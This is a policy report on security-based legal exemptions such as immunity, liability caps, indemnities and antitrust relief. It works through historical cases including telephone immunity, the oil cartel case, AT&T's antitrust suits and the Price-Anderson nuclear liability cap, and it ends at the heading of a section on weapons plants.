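# Security-based legal exemptions for strategic industries and what they predict for AI

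## What a security-based exemption is and how one ends

In July 2008 the US Congress gave telephone companies immunity from lawsuits for allegedly helping the government eavesdrop without warrants after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The provision, now in the U.S. Code under *Protection of Persons Assisting the Government*, requires a court to dismiss such a suit once the Attorney General certifies that the company acted on one of several kinds of official order or request, or that it gave no help at all. The customers who had sued never got a ruling on whether the companies broke the law.

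That provision is a security-based exemption, which is relief from a generally applicable law, given to private firms on the argument that national security requires it. Oil companies, reactor operators, weapons makers and satellite exporters have all had such exemptions, and AI developers asked for them too in 2025 and 2026. An exemption usually costs the treasury nothing on the day a government grants it, which is part of its appeal. If something goes wrong later, who bears the cost depends on the form the relief takes.

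### One accident under six forms of relief

Suppose a company makes rocket propellant for the military. A tank explodes because the company was careless, and the neighbors lose $1 billion in homes, health and earnings. Under ordinary law, a court would make the company pay the whole sum.

A scope exclusion takes the activity out of the law altogether. If the legislature excluded military production from the compensation law, the company had no duty under that law, and the neighbors have no claim. Inspectors who work under the same law also have no authority to inspect the plant, before or after the accident.

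Immunity leaves the legal duty in place but blocks lawsuits over breaching it. The company may well have broken the law, and a regulator may still be able to fine it, but the court dismisses the neighbors' case without hearing evidence about the tank.

With an affirmative defense, the case goes ahead and the company has to prove, for instance, that it built the tank exactly as the military specified. If its odds of success are even, its expected bill is $500 million. The neighbors' lawyers get to question the engineers whether or not the defense succeeds.

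A liability cap limits total damages, say to $300 million. The neighbors bear any losses above that amount unless the legislature later votes to compensate them. Under an indemnity, the government promises in advance to pay the damages if the company loses in court.

Finally, a waiver is an official's decision to excuse a firm from a particular requirement, usually for a limited time. The company may have had a waiver from a rule on the thickness of tank walls. Such a waiver mainly affects how likely the tank is to explode. If it does explode, the neighbors can normally still sue, although they can no longer cite a broken rule as proof of carelessness.

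| Form of relief | Company pays | Neighbors bear | Taxpayers pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1 billion | $0 | $0 |
| Scope exclusion | $0 | $1 billion | $0 |
| Immunity | $0 | $1 billion | $0 |
| Affirmative defense, proved | $0 | $1 billion | $0 |
| Affirmative defense, not proved | $1 billion | $0 | $0 |
| Liability cap of $300 million | $300 million | $700 million | $0 |
| Indemnity | $0 | $0 | $1 billion |
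| Waiver of a safety rule | $1 billion | $0 | $0 |

The forms are ordered by how much of the ordinary law they displace, from most to least. A company would rank them differently, because full indemnity is worth as much to it as immunity, at least financially. The neighbors are far better off under indemnity. Legislatures also combine forms, most often a cap with an indemnity.

### Secrecy, state law and competition law

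The state secrets privilege can also shield firms from lawsuits, though it was not designed to help them. It lets the US government keep evidence out of court when disclosure would harm national security. *The State Secrets Privilege* (Elsea and Liu, 2022) traces it to two Supreme Court cases. In *Totten* (1876), the estate of a Union spy sued for payment for his Civil War espionage, and the Court dismissed the case because its whole subject was secret. In *Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilians killed in the crash of a military aircraft that was testing secret equipment asked for the accident report, and the Air Force refused. The Court upheld the refusal without requiring a judge to read the report, partly because the Air Force had offered the surviving crew as witnesses.

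*Reynolds* still governs the state secrets privilege. The head of the department concerned must claim the privilege after personally considering the matter, and the court must find a reasonable danger that disclosure would expose military matters. Once a court accepts the claim, the other side's need for the evidence cannot overcome it, however great that need is. Judges disagree about whether the case should then continue without the evidence or end.

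Judges also differ in how closely they check the government's claims. According to Brookings' *Executive Privilege and State Secrets Doctrine*, Heidi Kitrosser, a law professor at Northwestern University, told congressional staff in 2025 that some judges read the disputed material in private while others rely entirely on the government's sworn statements. *Reynolds* is the standard cautionary tale about relying on such statements. Decades later, a daughter of one of the dead men found the declassified accident report online, and the families alleged that it contained nothing about secret equipment. They lost again because a federal court thought the report might reasonably have revealed something about Air Force engineering.

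The state secrets privilege belongs to the government, and a private firm can neither claim nor waive it. It often works much like immunity for a firm facing a lawsuit, because the plaintiffs cannot prove their case. It can also hurt the firm. In *General Dynamics* (2011), the government accused a defense contractor of breaching a contract, and the contractor had a plausible defense that it could not argue without exposing stealth technology. The Supreme Court left both sides where they had stood before the suit.

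Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, matters because most American accident suits rest on state law. The telephone statute, for example, bars states from investigating a company's alleged help to the intelligence agencies or penalizing the company for it. Sometimes Congress replaces the state rule with a federal one, so the firm answers to federal regulators instead of state ones. When Congress doesn't replace the state rule, preemption comes close to a scope exclusion.

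An antitrust exemption lets competitors do together what competition law would otherwise forbid. American courts treat some agreements among competitors, chiefly those to fix prices or divide up markets, as illegal whether or not they did any harm. They judge most others, such as joint research, by their effects on competition. An exemption is therefore most useful to firms that want to coordinate prices or output, while a research venture mainly gains certainty that it is legal.

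### The Defense Production Act

Several of the cases involve the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950, early in the Korean War. *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (Neenan and Nicastro, 2023) describes it as a broad set of presidential powers to influence industry for the sake of national defense. Three of its titles remain, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Title I lets the president require firms to accept government contracts and put them ahead of other work. Title III allows loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production. Title VII holds the general provisions, including the power to set up voluntary agreements, which are government-supervised agreements among competitors that carry antitrust protection under section 708 of the Act. Recent presidents have interpreted "national defense" broadly, using the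 Act for vaccines, clean energy and minerals. In October 2026, Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) described $42 million for a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York and up to $425 million for upgrades to 13 coal-fired power plants. A bill that a House committee approved 41 to 0 in April 2026 would confine Title I to national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies.

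### Who grants relief, and how it ends

"Reversal" covers four events. A legislature can repeal an exemption or let it lapse by not renewing it. Someone with authority over the exemption can narrow it, so that it survives but covers fewer firms, acts or years. Or a court can strike it down, as the telephone customers asked a federal appeals court to do before it upheld the immunity in 2011 (*In re National Security Agency Telecommunications Records Litigation*, FindLaw). The likely form of reversal depends a good deal on who granted the exemption.

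Repealing a statute takes a new majority, so the firms that benefit from the statute only have to prevent one from forming. A sunset clause sets a date on which the law expires unless the legislature renews it, so in principle the firms need a majority to keep it. The Defense Production Act has had such a clause from the start, and in 1953 Congress let four of the original seven titles expire, including the powers to requisition property and to set prices and wages. Since then Congress has usually renewed the Act. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, counts at least 53 reauthorizations since 1950 and at least two lapses in the last forty years, from October 1990 through August 1991 and from October through November 2025. Congress revived the Act after both lapses.

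The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of the August draft of a stopgap spending act, moved the Defense Production Act's expiry from September 30 to December 11, 2026. The stopgap became law in early September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. But a law's sunset clause may not cover the exemption inside it. The section on voluntary agreements is one of a few that never expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), so the antitrust protection stayed in force when most of the Act lapsed in the fall of 2025.

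Relief from a president or an agency is easier to undo because a successor can usually sign an order withdrawing it, within the limits of the statute that authorizes it. In April 2026, for example, President Trump determined that natural gas capacity was essential to national defense. A later president could reverse that determination, though the money might already have been spent.

Courts also create relief, and later courts can narrow it. Congress's power to narrow it is less certain. Kitrosser regards the state secrets privilege as judge-made law that Congress may regulate, while others ground it in the president's constitutional powers. In *FBI v. Fazaga* (2022), the Supreme Court held that a statute governing how judges review classified surveillance material had not displaced the privilege, which suggests that Congress would at least have to state explicitly that it was doing so.

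Exemptions granted by contract are the hardest to take back, because the government can decline to sign new indemnity agreements but still owes what it promised in the existing ones.

An exemption for past conduct leaves almost nothing to reverse. It takes effect once, when the court dismisses the suits, and repeal ten years later would not ordinarily revive them.

### The case for exemptions

Four arguments recur, and they do not all support the same kind of relief.

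Supporters most often argue that the state needs the firm. In its 2007 report on telephone immunity, the U.S. Senate intelligence committee said that the intelligence agencies cannot get the intelligence they need "without assistance from these companies", and that companies facing enormous damages claims might refuse to help next time. The strength of this argument depends on whether firms are free to refuse. Where the government can compel the work, as it often can under Title I of the Defense Production Act, the firm hardly needs an inducement.

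Exemptions can also be defended as fair. If officials asked a firm to do something and assured it in writing that the act was lawful, it seems wrong to hold the firm liable. This argument is persuasive, but only for acts the government requested. The Senate committee accepted this limit and called its own proposal a "one-time response" to an unparalleled national experience.

Another argument for exemptions is that some risks are hard to insure. Insurers price a risk from past losses, and they have few to use for terrorist attacks or reactor accidents. They may refuse cover or offer much less than the possible loss, and a firm may reasonably decline a contract that could bankrupt it. This argument supports a cap on liability or an indemnity. Immunity goes further than the problem requires, and any relief given for this reason should presumably shrink as insurers learn to price the risk.

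Supporters also warn that a trial would expose secrets. The government already has the state secrets privilege to guard against this, so the stronger argument is that secrecy can keep a firm from defending itself. The Senate committee observed that telephone companies could not use existing legal protections because the government treated whether they had helped at all as a secret. That is a good reason to let a judge examine the papers in private, but a much weaker reason to change who pays.

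### The case against

Economists object that these exemptions weaken deterrence, as the propellant plant shows. Suppose a $50 million safety system would cut the chance of the $1 billion explosion from 12% to 2%. It would prevent $100 million in expected losses, so a fully liable company would buy it. Under the $300 million cap, the system would save the company only $30 million, so a company that considered only its liability would not buy it. Firms have other reasons to avoid explosions, and a regulator can order the system installed. But the regulator then has to enforce precautions that liability used to encourage, and the same exemption may have weakened the regulator. An affirmative defense weakens deterrence less if the firm can win only by proving that it took the right precautions.

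The Senate committee limited the special immunity to past acts because it worried about a version of this problem. Telephone companies can demand proper legal papers before they hand over anyone's calls, and a promise of future immunity would remove their reason to do so.

The most obvious objection is that victims can end up subsidizing national defense without having agreed to it. In three rows of the table the neighbors bear the whole loss, and under the cap they bear most of it. An indemnity compensates them with public money, which may be why legislatures do not always choose it.

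Lawsuits also produce information, such as internal documents, sworn testimony and a public judgment. When the Senate debated immunity for telephone companies, Senator Russ Feingold objected that it would protect companies alleged to have joined an illegal program that over 70 senators still knew almost nothing about (Congressional Record, *FISA Amendments Act of 2008*, 2008). Ending the suits removed one of the few ways anyone outside the government might have learned more.

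Critics also worry that exemptions entrench existing firms. An exemption written for an industry's current members lowers their costs and may leave newcomers to face the full law. It also gives those members a reason to defend it. In November 2026, banks, utilities and other industries were pressing Congress to extend through 2035 the liability protections in a 2015 law on sharing cyber-threat information (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Such lobbying helps explain why renewal is so common, though it doesn't prove that the protections are unjustified.

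### Five questions for each case

For each of the nine historical cases, this report covers what the government granted and on what argument, how long the relief was meant to last, what changed it (if anything did), and what oversight followed from regulators, courts, legislators or auditors. The oversight is the hardest to determine, because an exemption can remove the records that would show its effects.

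The cases deliberately vary in industry, decade and form of relief, and one is European. They are not a random sample, so the share that ended in reversal is not an estimate of how often exemptions in general are reversed.

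## Antitrust relief for oil companies and AT&T

By early 1942 the US Justice Department had antitrust cases open against companies that were supplying the war effort. The War and Navy Departments feared that the cases were slowing production, and in March they proposed a way to postpone them. President Franklin Roosevelt approved the plan, with conditions, in *Statement Approving the Suspension of Anti-Trust Proceedings During the War* (1942). The Secretary of War or of the Navy had to study each case with the Attorney General and conclude that going ahead with it would jeopardize the war effort. The departments would announce each postponement, and they would not delay any case of actual fraud against the government. According to Time's *U.S. At War*, Roosevelt also wanted the statute of limitations revised so that the government could still punish guilty firms after the war.

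The firms had won only a delay, and the Justice Department revived cases in peacetime. Prosecutors had indicted General Electric in 1940 over a deal with the German firm Krupp to control the price of a hard metal used in machine tools, and a federal judge convicted the company in 1948. The department also resumed an investigation of the oil industry, with a very different outcome.

### The oil cartel case

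The Justice Department had subpoenaed oil company files in 1940 and 1941. It returned to the subject after the government cancelled the wartime suspension, then paused again in 1949 when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the other federal antitrust agency, began its own inquiry. The FTC's staff finished a report on the international petroleum cartel in October 1951, but the commission withheld it because of national security objections (Senate Subcommittee on Multinational Corporations, 1975, *Establishing the American Presence in the Middle East*). Another Senate committee published the report in 1952 without some passages that officials considered too sensitive.

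The government's case concerned seven companies. Five were American: Standard Oil of New Jersey (later Exxon), Socony-Vacuum (later Mobil), Standard Oil of California, Texaco and Gulf. The others were Royal Dutch Shell and the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, later British Petroleum. Prosecutors believed that a 1928 agreement had grown into a worldwide arrangement to divide markets and keep prices high. In June 1952 President Truman ordered a grand jury investigation, the usual first step toward criminal charges, and the Justice Department sent subpoenas to 21 companies.

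Iran nationalized Anglo-Iranian's oil fields in 1951. The big companies refused to market the oil, Iran's economy suffered, and American officials feared that the country would fall under Soviet influence. By late 1952 the State Department wanted the five American companies under grand jury investigation to help sell Iranian oil, because it thought no one else had enough tankers.

The National Security Council took up the conflict in January 1953. *Security and International Issues Arising From the Current Situation in Petroleum*, a paper by the Departments of State, Defense, and the Interior, set out the argument for ending the criminal case. It said that only Venezuela and the Middle East could meet the free world's need for imported oil, and that American companies' operations there were "for all practical purposes, instruments of our foreign policy". An indictment would help Soviet propagandists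 and encourage other countries to nationalize. A civil suit might end in a consent decree (a settlement that a judge enters as a court order), which would avoid a trial and lead to fewer "sensational disclosures". The paper conceded that dropping the matter altogether could look like hypocrisy. State and Defense recommended ending the grand jury's work, while Interior endorsed the analysis but took no position on the recommendation.

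The Justice Department replied that the cartel was itself a security threat. In *The Grand Jury Investigation of the International Oil Cartel*, it accused the companies of submitting collusive bids for military fuel and discouraging domestic drilling. It also alleged that at least three of them had overcharged the foreign aid agency by about $70 million in roughly three years. The department argued that a grand jury's secrecy would avoid the publicity that the diplomats feared, but this only partly answered their concern, since an indictment would have been public. Its argument about timing was more persuasive. It estimated that an indictment and trial would take 12 to 15 months, compared with four to six years for a civil case.

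Truman chose the civil case. He told Leonard Emmerglick, the lawyer leading the investigation, that he did so "with great reluctance" and only because General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had assured him that national security required it. In his letter to the Attorney General, Truman (1953) made the change conditional on the companies agreeing to produce for the civil suit the records that the grand jury had demanded. The companies refused, according to The Press' *World Oil* (1953). The government ended the criminal investigation anyway.

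The Justice Department filed the civil suit on April 21, 1953, three months after Dwight Eisenhower became president, and named only the five American companies. Phleger (1953), the State Department's legal adviser, recorded in *Civil Anti-trust Oil Case* that the Attorney General had dropped Anglo-Iranian, Shell and Aramco (the American companies' joint venture in Saudi Arabia) at the State Department's request. The Senate subcommittee later attributed the omission of the two European firms to limits on the court's jurisdiction, but Phleger's memo is better evidence because he wrote it on the day of the filing.

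### Clearance for the Iranian consortium

In August 1953 the Iranian military overthrew Prime Minister Mohammad Mossadegh with covert help from the Central Intelligence Agency. The US government wanted to get oil money to the restored Shah quickly. That month the National Security Council instructed the Attorney General to assume that antitrust enforcement against Western oil companies in the region "may be deemed secondary" to national security. Under the plan that emerged, the big companies would form a consortium to produce and market Iran's oil.

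On December 30, Attorney General Herbert Brownell told the council that its Iran policy was contrary to the antitrust laws, and the two senior State Department officials present agreed that he was substantially right. The National Security Council (1953) minutes also record that he thought section 708 of the Defense Production Act protected the companies while they discussed the plan but not while they carried it out, and that Congress would have to pass a law to protect them at that stage.

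Three weeks later Brownell reversed himself, although no new law had been passed. The companies had met in London and told the president's envoy, Herbert Hoover Jr., that progress would suffer if the government actively pressed the cartel suit. Hoover warned Washington that suspending the talks over antitrust concerns might have the gravest consequences. On January 21, 1954, Brownell advised Eisenhower that the proposed consortium "would not in itself constitute a violation of the antitrust laws", citing the council's finding that national security required American participation.

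His own staff disagreed. That September, Kenneth Harkins, a lawyer in the antitrust division, noted that the antitrust laws contained no national security exception, so the council's finding was irrelevant to whether the arrangement was legal. Emmerglick argued that Congress had written section 708 for exactly this situation. Truman had planned to use it. But section 708 then required the Attorney General to report to Congress at least every three months on the anticompetitive effects of each agreement. Emmerglick later inferred that the Eisenhower administration had avoided it to keep Congress out. That inference may be too harsh, because officials briefed nine congressional leaders the day after the decision and none objected, but the private briefing gave Congress no continuing role.

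Anglo-Iranian took 40% of the consortium, Shell 14%, a French company 6% and the five American companies 8% each. The antitrust division had wanted to bring in smaller American firms to create price competition. After those firms complained, each of the five gave up one percentage point. Eleven small companies, which had applied for a combined 36%, divided the resulting 5%. When a senator asked an Exxon executive whether their inclusion was window dressing, he agreed that it was.

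The consortium also needed room in the market for Iran's oil. Aramco's owners told the king of Saudi Arabia that they could not increase production there much for a while, and he agreed. Competitors were coordinating their output, the kind of conduct the cartel suit was supposed to stop.

### How the oil suit ended

Brownell accepted that he could no longer attack joint production in court after approving it in Iran, so the suit concentrated on marketing. Standard Oil of New Jersey and Gulf settled in November 1960, and Texaco followed in 1963. Security still influenced the outcome. The judge who accepted the first settlements remarked that national defense made it important to settle with the other defendants too, according to a Justice Department memo cited in *Oil and Antitrust* (Kaufman, 1977). The department dropped its case against the remaining two companies in 1968.

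The decrees did restrict the oil companies. The N.Z. Press Association reported that the 1960 settlement made Standard Oil of New Jersey give up its joint ownership with Socony of Standard-Vacuum, a large marketing company in Africa, Asia and Australasia. Gulf's final decree in *United States v. Standard Oil Co. (New Jersey)* (Ryan, 1968) prohibited agreements with competitors to fix prices, divide markets or limit production. But it exempted joint production ventures abroad, including the partners' agreements on how much oil to produce and what to pay for it. When the decree expired in 1985, the government could not sue Gulf again on any claim in the original complaint.

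Emmerglick called the decrees "cosmetic". David Haberman, a Justice Department lawyer, reached much the same conclusion in a 1966 memo that Kaufman quotes. He wrote that the companies' power rested on joint ventures in production and refining, which the department had been "foreclosed from challenging". Nobody ever reversed the relief. The civil case took 15 years, much longer than the department had estimated. Much of what the public knows about the clearance comes from Senate hearings held two decades after it.

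### AT&T keeps Western Electric

In January 1949 the Justice Department filed an antitrust suit against AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephone service and bought its equipment from its own subsidiary, Western Electric. The department alleged anticompetitive practices in making and selling telephone equipment, and it asked the court to make AT&T sell Western. Four months later President Truman asked AT&T to take over management of Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory, and Western took on the job.

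Western's military work became AT&T's best argument. In 1952 Defense Secretary Robert Lovett asked the Justice Department to postpone the case because of the Korean War. In July 1953 his successor, Charles Wilson, wrote to Brownell that separating Western from AT&T would harm national defense. Stanley Barnes, who ran the antitrust division, had inherited 144 active cases and wanted to settle as many as he could. The website History of Computer Communications describes private meetings at which Justice Department officials said they might give up on separating Western if AT&T conceded enough for them to save face.

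The parties settled in January 1956, before trial, and AT&T kept Western Electric. Defense was not the only reason for this outcome, because the Federal Communications Commission, AT&T's regulator, had told the Justice Department that it did not favor forcing a sale, according to the Federal Judicial Center. In exchange for keeping Western, AT&T agreed to stay out of most businesses other than regulated telephone service and government work. It also had to license all its existing patents to other American companies, in nearly every case without royalties.

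A House antitrust subcommittee under Emanuel Celler investigated the settlement in 1958. It found that AT&T had largely drafted Wilson's letter, and in its 1959 report it condemned the decree as ineffective because Western remained the Bell companies' dominant supplier. The inquiry made the bargaining public but could not undo the settlement.

### What the patent licenses did

The licensing order mattered more than its critics expected, though mainly in other industries. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler, Nagler and colleagues, 2020) studies the 7,820 patents covered by the order, about 1.3% of all US patents then in force. New patents cite the earlier ones they build on, so the paper uses citations by other companies to measure follow-on invention. It compares each AT&T patent with patents from other owners that had the same technology class, publication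 year and number of citations before the 1949 suit. If citations to the two groups would otherwise have followed similar paths, the decree probably caused any gap that opened after it.

In a 2017 version of the study, citations to AT&T's patents rose by about 17% over the first five years, or roughly 1,000 extra citations. Young and small companies and individual inventors accounted for more than two-thirds of the increase. But the study found no increase in telecommunications itself. The economists argue that this was because a newcomer could now use AT&T's inventions to make telephone equipment but still had almost nobody to sell it to, since AT&T bought from Western.

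Citations are an imperfect measure of innovation, and the study cannot show what would have happened if AT&T had sold Western in 1956. It does suggest that AT&T's concession benefited the public but did little for competition in the market the government had sued over.

### The second suit and the breakup

In November 1974 the Justice Department sued AT&T again. This time it wanted to separate both Western Electric and the local telephone companies from the rest of the business. The Defense Department objected, as before. In 1981 Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger urged the Justice Department to drop the case and told senators that AT&T's network was essential to controlling the country's strategic forces.

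His department also produced a study of the harm that a breakup would do, which AT&T tried to use in court as an admission by the government. In *United States v. American Telephone and Telegraph* (1981), Judge Harold Greene observed that the technical parts relied on data from AT&T, and that a document AT&T had in effect produced could hardly count as the government's admission. Most of the study, however, gave the Defense Department's own opinions, which Greene accepted it had held since at least 1956. AT&T had thus helped write the security argument for leaving it intact in both suits. This does not make the argument wrong, since AT&T knew its network better than anyone, but officials had reason to seek a second opinion.

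The objection failed this time. William Baxter, the new head of the antitrust division, refused to drop the suit, and the White House did not make him. The trial had begun, and in September 1981 Greene refused to dismiss the case, finding the government's evidence strong. In the 1950s, officials had negotiated before any judge had heard the evidence. Congress was also considering legislation that AT&T thought might be much worse than Baxter's terms, according to History of Computer Communications. The company settled on January 8, 1982, keeping Western and the long-distance network but giving up its local telephone companies.

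A 1974 law required judges to decide whether antitrust settlements served the public interest, and Greene heard outside parties at a two-day hearing in June 1982. Court papers listed by the Online Archive of California show that he then demanded amendments, which both sides accepted that August. The breakup took effect on January 1, 1984. To address the military's worry, the decree required the separated local companies to maintain a single point of contact for national security and emergencies. The government could have asked for a similar requirement in 1956 instead of letting AT&T keep Western.

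### Voluntary agreements under section 708

Oil companies and AT&T both got their relief through private negotiations with officials. Section 708 offers a more public route and is the closest existing model for the antitrust exemption proposed for AI developers. In its original 1950 form, it gave companies immunity from antitrust prosecution for what they did under a voluntary agreement approved by the president.

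Congress rewrote the section in December 1975. The 1973 oil embargo had led the United States and other importing countries to set up the International Energy Agency and promise to share oil in an emergency. Governments needed the big oil companies to run the scheme because the companies had the tankers and the data. The companies would have to be allowed to discuss supplies with one another, less than a year after the Senate subcommittee had described the results of the Iranian clearance. Congress would allow this only under closer supervision.

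Under the revised section, the president or a Senate-confirmed official must first find conditions that may pose a direct threat to national defense or preparedness. The official needs the Attorney General's approval before consulting companies. A government employee chairs the meetings at which the companies draft the agreement, and the government keeps a full transcript. Meetings are generally open to interested outsiders, with exceptions for sensitive material. The sponsoring official must certify that the agreement is necessary. Finally, the Attorney General must consult the FTC's chair, find that no less anticompetitive arrangement could reasonably achieve the same purpose, and publish that finding, which Brownell did not have to make about Iran.

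An approved agreement lasts up to five years unless the government renews it. The Attorney General and the FTC monitor the companies' conduct, and the Attorney General can end or change the agreement. The companies must keep records for inspection.

The protection became weaker in 1975. It is now an affirmative defense, available only to a company that was developing or carrying out an approved agreement and followed the rules. The defense applies to criminal and civil cases under federal antitrust law and similar state laws. It fails if the company acted in order to violate those laws. It does not cover other claims, such as fraud or injury, though a separate provision protects against some breach-of-contract claims.

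The Energy Policy and Conservation Act, which became law within a week after the section 708 changes, gave oil companies a similar antitrust defense for taking part in the international oil-sharing program. The Maritime Administration has long used section 708 agreements to plan with shipping companies how to move military cargo in a war.

In August 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) adopted a five-year agreement that let manufacturers and distributors of protective equipment, medicines and other medical supplies share information and coordinate deliveries. Detailed "plans of action" set out what the companies could do for particular products, and the Attorney General also had to approve these plans. The safeguards slowed the process, and the agreement came months after the COVID-19 pandemic began. In the meantime, the Justice Department reviewed some companies' proposals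 individually and said that it did not intend to challenge them.

The Energy Department began using section 708 for nuclear fuel in 2025. That May, President Trump ordered the department to seek voluntary agreements with American nuclear companies, including agreements to buy enriched uranium jointly. In August it announced a Defense Production Act Consortium. The consortium covers work from mining and enrichment to recycling spent fuel, so suppliers and their customers may attend the same meetings. Joint buying could give new enrichment plants the guaranteed orders they need for financing. It could also let the largest buyers shape the market before smaller reactor developers are ready to purchase. The Attorney General has to weigh effects like this before approving an agreement.

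## Nuclear power and nuclear weapons plants

The nuclear industry had special legal treatment long before its 2025 fuel consortium. In 1957 Congress capped a power reactor owner's liability to the public for an accident, and it has since extended that protection to 2065. The contractors that ran the country's nuclear weapons plants had a much broader exemption. They worked in secret under the government's own safety rules, and the government promised to pay any damages. Courts and Congress ended most of that arrangement between 1984 and 1992 but left the government's promise to pay in place.

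### Why Congress capped liability

Before 1954 only the federal government could own a reactor. The Atomic Energy Act of that year let private companies build them under licenses from the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which also made nuclear weapons. Britain and the Soviet Union were building power reactors too, and supporters argued that the United States must not fall behind. This security argument was looser than the one for the Iranian oil consortium, because the armed forces did not depend on civilian reactors and much of the case was that the country would benefit from a new industry.

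Reactor makers such as General Electric and Westinghouse feared that a single accident could cost more than the company was worth. Insurers pooled their money and offered about $60 million of cover per reactor, a record for a single industrial risk. But WASH-740, a March 1957 study by Brookhaven National Laboratory for the AEC, put the worst case at 3,400 deaths and $7 billion in property damage. Brookhaven considered such an accident very unlikely but could not reliably estimate its probability. Manufacturers told Congress that they would leave the field unless it limited their liability.

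Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act that September. Reactor owners had to buy the $60 million of insurance, and the government would indemnify them for the next $500 million. The act capped liability at the total, $560 million, which was 8% of the property damage in the Brookhaven study's worst case. The protection also covered suppliers and anyone else a court might hold responsible. Congress set the law to expire after ten years, expecting that insurers would have learned to price the risk by then.

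Under the original Act, victims still had to win under ordinary state law, which could require proving negligence inside a plant they knew nothing about. In 1966 Congress required reactor owners to waive most legal defenses after a severe release of radiation, so that victims would have to prove harm and its cause, but not fault. The waiver applies only if the regulator declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", and no regulator ever has.

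In 1975 Congress began moving the cost from taxpayers to the industry. If an accident exhausted the damaged plant's insurance, the operators of all large reactors in the country would owe a "retrospective premium" of up to $5 million per reactor. As companies opened more reactors, these premiums replaced the government's indemnity, which ended for large reactors in 1982. The cap on liability then rose with each new reactor, and Congress later increased the premium.

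### Who would pay for a $20 billion accident

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is now the regulator, having taken over licensing from the AEC in 1975. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, each site carries $500 million of private insurance, and each of 95 reactors can owe about $158 million more. A 5% surcharge adds roughly $7.9 million per reactor. Suppose an accident at a plant with one reactor does $20 billion of damage to the public.

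| Who bears the loss | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| The site's insurers | First layer | $0.50 billion |
| Owner of the damaged reactor | 1 × $165.9 million | $0.17 billion |
| Owners of the other 94 reactors | 94 × $165.9 million | $15.59 billion |
| Victims, unless Congress votes more money | Remainder | $3.74 billion |

If a reactor failed, its owner would pay less than 1% of the public's losses, the same share as the owner of a reactor a thousand miles away. The owner would also lose the plant, which is a strong reason to be careful. The NRC separately requires at least $1.06 billion of insurance for stabilizing and decontaminating the site.

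Victims might wait years for the money. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) notes that operators can owe no more than $24.7 million per reactor a year, so the industry would pay about $2.3 billion a year and take almost seven years to pay its full share. Once payments exceed 15% of the available funds, a federal court has to approve a plan for who gets paid first. If damages exceed the liability cap, the law commits Congress to consider further relief but does not specify a source of funds.

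### The Supreme Court upholds the cap

An environmental group, a labor union and people living near two planned Duke Power plants in the Carolinas challenged the cap. They argued that the Constitution did not let Congress take away their right to full compensation. In 1977 a federal judge agreed, partly because victims of a large accident had no guarantee of recovering their losses.

The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978). It treated the cap as ordinary economic regulation, which needs only a rational basis, and accepted the encouragement of private nuclear power as that basis. It also found that victims received a fair substitute for their old rights: a $560 million fund, the waiver of defenses and Congress's commitment to act if the fund ran out. The Court observed that without the Act, victims might win a judgment against a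 utility that could not pay it.

To sue, the neighbors had to show that the Act was harming them, and they did so with evidence that Duke would probably not have built the plants without it. The Court accepted that finding, but proof that the cap worked also helped to show that Congress had acted rationally.

### Three Mile Island and the size of the subsidy

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Insurance adjusters advanced living expenses to families who evacuated, and the insurers later reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. They also settled a class action over economic losses. According to the NRC, the insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, about half of the $140 million then available in the first layer of insurance. The last litigation ended in 2003.

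People with health claims did much worse. In 1980 the NRC decided that too little radiation had escaped for the accident to count as an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, so the waiver of defenses never took effect. In 1996 a federal judge dismissed the claims of about 2,000 people for lack of evidence that they had received harmful doses. The system quickly paid hotel bills, but Three Mile Island provides little evidence of how it would handle thousands of serious injuries.

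No American accident has reached the second layer, so the value of the cap is very hard to estimate because it depends entirely on accidents that have not happened. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell (1990) inferred the odds of large accidents from the premiums insurers charged for the first layer. They put the subsidy at about $60 million per reactor per year before 1982 and about $22 million after Congress raised the cap in 1988. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes (1998) corrected their calculation and got about $2.3 million for the later period. The Congressional Budget Office's 2008 estimate was about $600,000, less than 1% of the cost of power from a new plant.

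A simple calculation shows how estimates can differ this much. Suppose an accident does $100 billion of damage, a little more than the $90 billion in public losses that media reports attribute to the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan. About $84 billion of that would be above the cap for one American reactor. The expected uncovered loss per reactor is $84,000 a year if the annual chance of such an accident is one in a million, and $8.4 million if it is one in 10,000. There have been too few accidents to tell which figure is closer, and the expected loss also depends on the size of the worst case and the level of the cap.

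The expected uncovered loss also differs somewhat from the benefit to the owner. A utility with $10 billion in assets could never pay $84 billion, so bankruptcy would limit its liability even if Congress repealed the Act. Estimates that compare the cap with unlimited liability therefore overstate how much the cap changes a small utility's incentives. They are more reasonable as estimates of the risk the public bears.

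### Renewal without a deadline for existing plants

Congress has extended the Act five times, for 10 years in 1965 and again in 1975, then for 15, 20 and, in 2024, 40 years. The expiry date gives Congress little leverage over existing plants. A reactor keeps its coverage for as long as it operates, and only new reactors need an extension, according to the Congressional Research Service. The authority to cover new reactors lapsed for more than a year before the 2005 renewal, with no practical effect because nobody was building any.

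The original hope that insurers would take over has not come true either. Private cover per site has grown from $60 million in 1957 to $500 million, but the 1957 figure is worth nearly $700 million in today's money, so insurers offer less in real terms than they did at the start, despite almost seventy years of experience. The total available to victims has grown about two and a half times in real terms because reactor owners have promised to pay for each other's accidents.

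### The weapons plants regulate themselves

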